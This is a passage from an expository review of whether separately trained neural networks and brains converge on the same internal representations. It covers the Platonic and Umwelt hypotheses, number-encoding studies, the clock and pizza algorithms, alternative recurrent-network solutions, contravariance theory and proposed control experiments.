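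Brains and artificial networks also have much less in common than two artificial networks do. Simony, Grossman and Malach (2024), in *Brain-machine convergent evolution*, argue that parallels between them are informative because the systems are so different. A brain develops from living cells under the influence of genes and experience, while a computer adjusts a network's weights to reduce a numerical error. If both arrive at the same structure, the details of either process are unlikely to explain it.

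Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment between Brains and AI*, looked for such parallels in 594 vision models and 36 language models. They gave the vision models photographs and the language models captions of them, then compared the models' activity with brain scans of people looking at the same photographs. Models that performed better on standard tests tended to be more like the brain, with a correlation of 0.53 for vision models and 0.89 for language models. During training, similarity to the brain tended to appear before good performance. The 2025 version suggested that brain-like representations might be a necessary step, but the 2026 conference abstract calls them only a correlate of learning that emerges early. The weaker claim is safer, because something that appears early need not cause what follows.

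The number of models makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The p-value for the vision models is below $2\times10^{-44}$, about what the standard test gives for 594 independent cases. If those models carried only as much information as 30 independent ones, the same correlation would have a p-value of about 0.003. The language models come from a few families and include both Llama 3.1 and a fine-tuned version of it.

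Another concern is that Shen and colleagues measured similarity with CKA, which can rise with a network's width even when there is no real correspondence. Larger language models tend to be both wider and more capable, so width could explain part of their correlation. This explanation is less likely for vision models, where the correlation held across different sizes.

### The Umwelt hypothesis

*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) proposes that systems develop similar representations to the extent that their constraints overlap. An animal's constraints include its surroundings, senses, body, goals and energy supply, while a network's include its architecture, data and objective. *Umwelt* is the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's word for the part of the world that an animal can sense and act on, which for a bee includes ultraviolet light but not red.

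According to the Platonic representation hypothesis, differences between capable systems are mostly errors or unfinished learning. Bosch and colleagues, by contrast, expect some systems to share some representations and many of the differences to be useful. For example, mantis shrimps have sixteen types of photoreceptor and people have three, but that doesn't make either eye defective.

Such examples don't favor either hypothesis, because Huh and colleagues had already accepted that systems with different information will differ. Better evidence comes from systems that receive the same information and use it differently. For instance, many vision models rely more on an object's texture, while people rely more on its shape.

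Bosch and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that brains and networks are independent cases. People took the photographs that vision models learn from, mostly in places where people live, and chose the labels for the objects in them. The networks' designs also borrow from the brain, for example by processing an image in a series of stages. The networks' likeness to the human brain may therefore come partly from these human choices.

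Any two systems share some constraints and differ in others, so a supporter of the hypothesis can explain any result after the fact. To make the hypothesis testable, its supporters must specify in advance which constraints matter and how much similarity they should produce.

### What recurs in 162 vision models

*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* scored each of its 8,100 dimensions from 0, for chance agreement with other models, to 1, for perfect agreement. The highest score was 0.54, while repeated analyses of a single model typically agreed at 0.84. Even the most widespread dimensions were therefore far from identical across models.

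The study then compared groups of models that differed mainly in one respect:

| What differed | Models compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 64 | No significant difference |
| Size of the labelled image collection | 12 | No significant difference |
| Method of learning from unlabelled images | 10 | Large difference, but not significant after correction (p = 0.065) |
| Task, with the same images and architecture | 23 | Clear difference |

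The paper concludes that no single factor accounts for the recurring dimensions. That is a reasonable summary, but several groups were too small to rule out an effect. The two kinds of method in the third row differed by 1.76 standard deviations.

Changing the task had the clearest effect. Networks trained to recognise objects or scenes had more widely shared dimensions than networks trained on tasks such as removing noise from an image. Task type accounted for about 60 per cent of the variation in their scores. Narrow training data also seemed to matter, since a network trained only on faces scored 0.056, compared with just over 0.10 for similar networks trained on varied objects.

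Models with more widely shared dimensions were better at predicting activity in a monkey's visual cortex (a correlation of 0.74) and people's judgements of which objects are alike (0.76), but they were no better at classifying images. The paper suggests that shared dimensions reflect the visual world itself, but the Umwelt hypothesis explains the results equally well. A model's dimensions count as widely shared when they resemble those of the other 161 models, and the paper acknowledges that its sample favours models for tasks that people find useful. When researchers trained nine models further on human judgements of similarity, eight became more like the other models.

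### Number patterns that only some models can use

Two models can also share a pattern that only one of them can use. For example, language models represent numbers with regularities that have periods of 2, 5 and 10. Fu and colleagues trained several designs on the same text and tested whether a simple classifier could work out a number's last digit from its embedding. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect), a transformer scored 85 and Gated DeltaNet, a newer recurrent design, scored 78. The LSTM, an older recurrent design, scored close to 0, although its period-10 regularity was stronger than the transformer's.

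A simplified version of their proof shows how this can happen. Each number $n$ has the position $r + Bm$, where $r$ is 0 for even numbers and 1 for odd ones, and $m$ is $n/2$ rounded down.

| Number | Position if $B = 0.001$ | Position if $B = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.001 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.002 | 2 |
| 5 | 1.002 | 3 |

In both columns, the odd numbers are on average exactly 1 higher than the even ones, so the period-2 pattern is equally strong. In the first column, a cut at 0.75 separates odd from even for every number up to 999. In the second, 1 and 2 have the same position, so no cut can separate them.

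Fu and colleagues also replaced every number in the training text with one drawn at random according to how common each number was. The regularities remained, but the classifier's score fell to chance. When they instead exchanged numbers between passages, so that the numbers no longer fitted the surrounding words, the score fell from 85 to 29. The frequency of numbers is therefore enough to produce the regularities, but not to make them usable.

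Usability also depended on the design and the optimiser. Changing the optimiser lowered the transformer's score from 85 to 72. Adding residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged, allowed the LSTM to learn a usable structure.

Networks trained only on addition show how a task can force this structure. In Fu and colleagues' networks, each group of up to three digits is one token, so adding nine-digit numbers requires finding sums that start again from 0 after 999. Networks trained on this task with two different optimisers all learned the same usable structure. When the task was adding three-digit numbers with sums up to 999, every number was a single token and no sum started again from 0, and the structure depended on the optimiser and the seed. Whether addition required the structure therefore depended on how people had divided the digits.

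### Equal output with different insides

Networks that produce the same answers can work differently. In 2019, Maheswaranathan and colleagues studied large populations of recurrent networks. According to Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, that study found that changing a network's design could make its representations look different, but the underlying dynamics were often the same.

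In 2023 Zhong and colleagues described networks that used different algorithms for modular addition, in which numbers start again after reaching a maximum, as on a clock face. They called the algorithms the "clock" and the "pizza". Both place the numbers around a circle. The clock algorithm adds their angles, so 3 o'clock (90 degrees) and 5 o'clock (150 degrees) give 240 degrees, or 8 o'clock.

The pizza algorithm uses the midpoint between the two numbers on a clock face. The pairs 3 and 5, and 2 and 6, both add up to 8, and their midpoints both lie towards 4. The midpoint of 9 and 11 lies towards 10, at the other end of the same line through the centre, and their sum of 20 is also 8 on a clock. The line therefore identifies the answer. The method fails for 1 and 7, whose midpoint is the centre, so a network needs more than one circle. Small changes in design or starting weights could determine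 which algorithm a network learned.

Qian and Pehlevan's experiment shows that an alternative can exist even if ordinary training never finds it. Their networks received two noisy signals and a cue, and had to keep a running total of the signal that the cue selected. All 40 networks trained in the usual way (ten seeds at each of four scales of starting weights) stored the total as a position along a line of nearly stable states. If the runs were independent, this would imply with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 7 per cent of such runs use another solution.

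The researchers then penalised a new network if its activity could predict the activity of the first. The new network learned the task using oscillating activity instead of such a line. The researchers also found alternative solutions for two other tasks, and some of these did better than the usual solution in difficult or unfamiliar conditions. The match among the 40 networks therefore reflected the training method's bias towards simple solutions, much as Gouldian repetition reflects inherited development.

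On other tasks, ordinary training is enough to produce varied solutions. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) describes several tasks on which networks with identical settings learned qualitatively different solutions, and *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports the same for switching between rhythms.

A different training process can also change what happens inside a network without changing its output. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull, one evolved gradually in an open-ended search and the other trained conventionally. Each network takes a point's coordinates and returns its colour, so the picture shows its output for every possible input. The researchers also displayed each neuron's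 activity as a picture, and these pictures were radically different in the two networks.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out mathematically how much freedom equal output leaves. The simplest case has one input $x$ and one hidden neuron between input and output:

$$\text{hidden activity} = w_1x, \qquad \text{output} = w_2w_1x.$$

The weights $(1, 1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$ give the same output, but the second pair makes the hidden activity ten times as large. A layer with many neurons has much more freedom, because its activity can also be rotated and stretched if the next layer's weights undo the change. Braun and colleagues arranged one network's hidden activity in the shape of an elephant without changing its output.

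Noise in the input does not favour either pair of weights, because its effect depends only on their product. But if each weight varies randomly with a small variance $\sigma^2$, the average squared error is approximately

$$\sigma^2(w_1^2+w_2^2)\,x^2.$$

The sum in brackets is 2 for the first pair and about 100 for the second. Braun and colleagues proved a general version for two-layer linear networks. In the networks that best withstand noise in the weights, the training data alone determine how similar the hidden activity is for any two inputs. Neither good performance on new data nor resistance to noisy inputs forces this pattern. Experiments with nonlinear networks supported the same conclusion.

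This nearly proves that the task forces a structure, but the structure is a pattern of similarities, and individual neurons can still differ. The proof also requires a condition beyond the task. If training favours small weights, separately trained networks may become alike for that reason, even if the task allows many other representations.

### Do harder tasks leave fewer solutions?

In 2024 the philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins proposed that, for networks of a given size, harder tasks have fewer solutions, and those solutions are more alike. They called this the principle of contravariance. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) turned it into theorems about networks with several layers.

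Their first theorem concerns networks whose activity matches up to a linear transformation, meaning that one can stretch, rotate and shift it to fit the other. A common type of artificial neuron gives no output until its input passes a threshold, after which its output rises in a straight line. Its response therefore has a bend, which a linear transformation can't remove. If two networks match in this way both before and after the bends, the bends must occur in the same places, so individual neurons must match too. For a layer of $d$ neurons,

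$$\text{share of matching neurons} \geq \frac{m}{d},$$

where $m$ is the smallest number of neurons whose bends the task requires. If a layer has 100 neurons and the task requires 80 of them, at least 80 will match.

A further theorem covers networks with no redundant neurons. If two such networks match at a late layer, they also match at the earlier layers, apart from rare exceptions. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between brains and networks is "probably inevitable" for tasks that are hard enough.

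That conclusion depends on assumptions that they leave to future work. Real networks and brains may have many redundant neurons, and training could favour the exceptions. Braun and colleagues were able to change a network's representations without affecting its output by adding neurons with no outgoing connections. Nobody seems to have measured $m$ for a realistic task, though Yamins and Nayebi argue that it is often a substantial share of the neurons in a layer.

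Kapoor and colleagues found no sign that separately trained vision transformers match neuron by neuron, beyond their similar overall geometry. Based on the theory, Yamins and Nayebi expect matching neurons elsewhere in the same networks, inside the blocks that process the signal rather than in the main stream that carries it between blocks.

Evidence on difficulty itself is limited. Yamins and Nayebi cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues in which harder tasks made the dynamics of recurrent networks more alike across seeds, though their weights differed more. But Fu and colleagues' results suggest that difficulty is not enough. Networks trained to add six-digit numbers in base 10 learned to represent remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10, and those trained in base 15 learned remainders for 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, the regularities had arbitrary periods and the classifier stayed at chance.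 Fu and colleagues argue that a network can split the problem into smaller ones in bases 10 and 15 because these are products of different primes, but not in base 16, which is a power of a single prime.

### Experiments that would separate the task from shared training

Several comparisons could show whether a structure comes from the task:

| Experiment | If the task forces the structure | If shared training explains it |
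|---|---|---|
| Keep the task; change the data, architecture and optimiser | The structure remains | It becomes less common |
| Change the task; keep everything else | It becomes less common | It remains |
| Keep the task; remove a suspected regularity from the data | It remains | It disappears |
| Keep the task and penalise the structure | Performance falls | Another structure works as well |

The first experiment should vary the dataset, architecture and optimiser independently. Three of each make 27 combinations, and training each combination with three seeds would take 81 runs. Of the possible pairs of combinations, 108 have no dataset, architecture or optimiser in common, and these are the nearest equivalent to distantly related lineages. Comparing them with pairs of networks that differ only in their seed would show how much similarity comes from sharing all three. The researchers would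 also need to know that no network had been trained on another's output.

The comparison between brains and networks needs a similar control. Dittrich and Kinne (2025), in *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency*, accept that shared images, tasks and designs could explain why networks resemble brains. They propose keeping the basic data and architecture fixed while varying the kinds of change that a network must handle during training. If accuracy on familiar images fully predicts how brain-like the networks are, those shared factors are a sufficient explanation. They expect networks trained on the changes an animal encounters to be more brain-like than accuracy alone would predict.

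Bosch and colleagues recommend moving further from human data, for example to smell or echolocation. Researchers could train networks to recognise objects from a bat's echoes and compare them with the brains of both bats and people. Under the Umwelt hypothesis, the networks should resemble the bat's brain more closely. If there is one best representation of the objects, the networks should become more like both brains as they improve, at least for properties that both echoes and light reveal.
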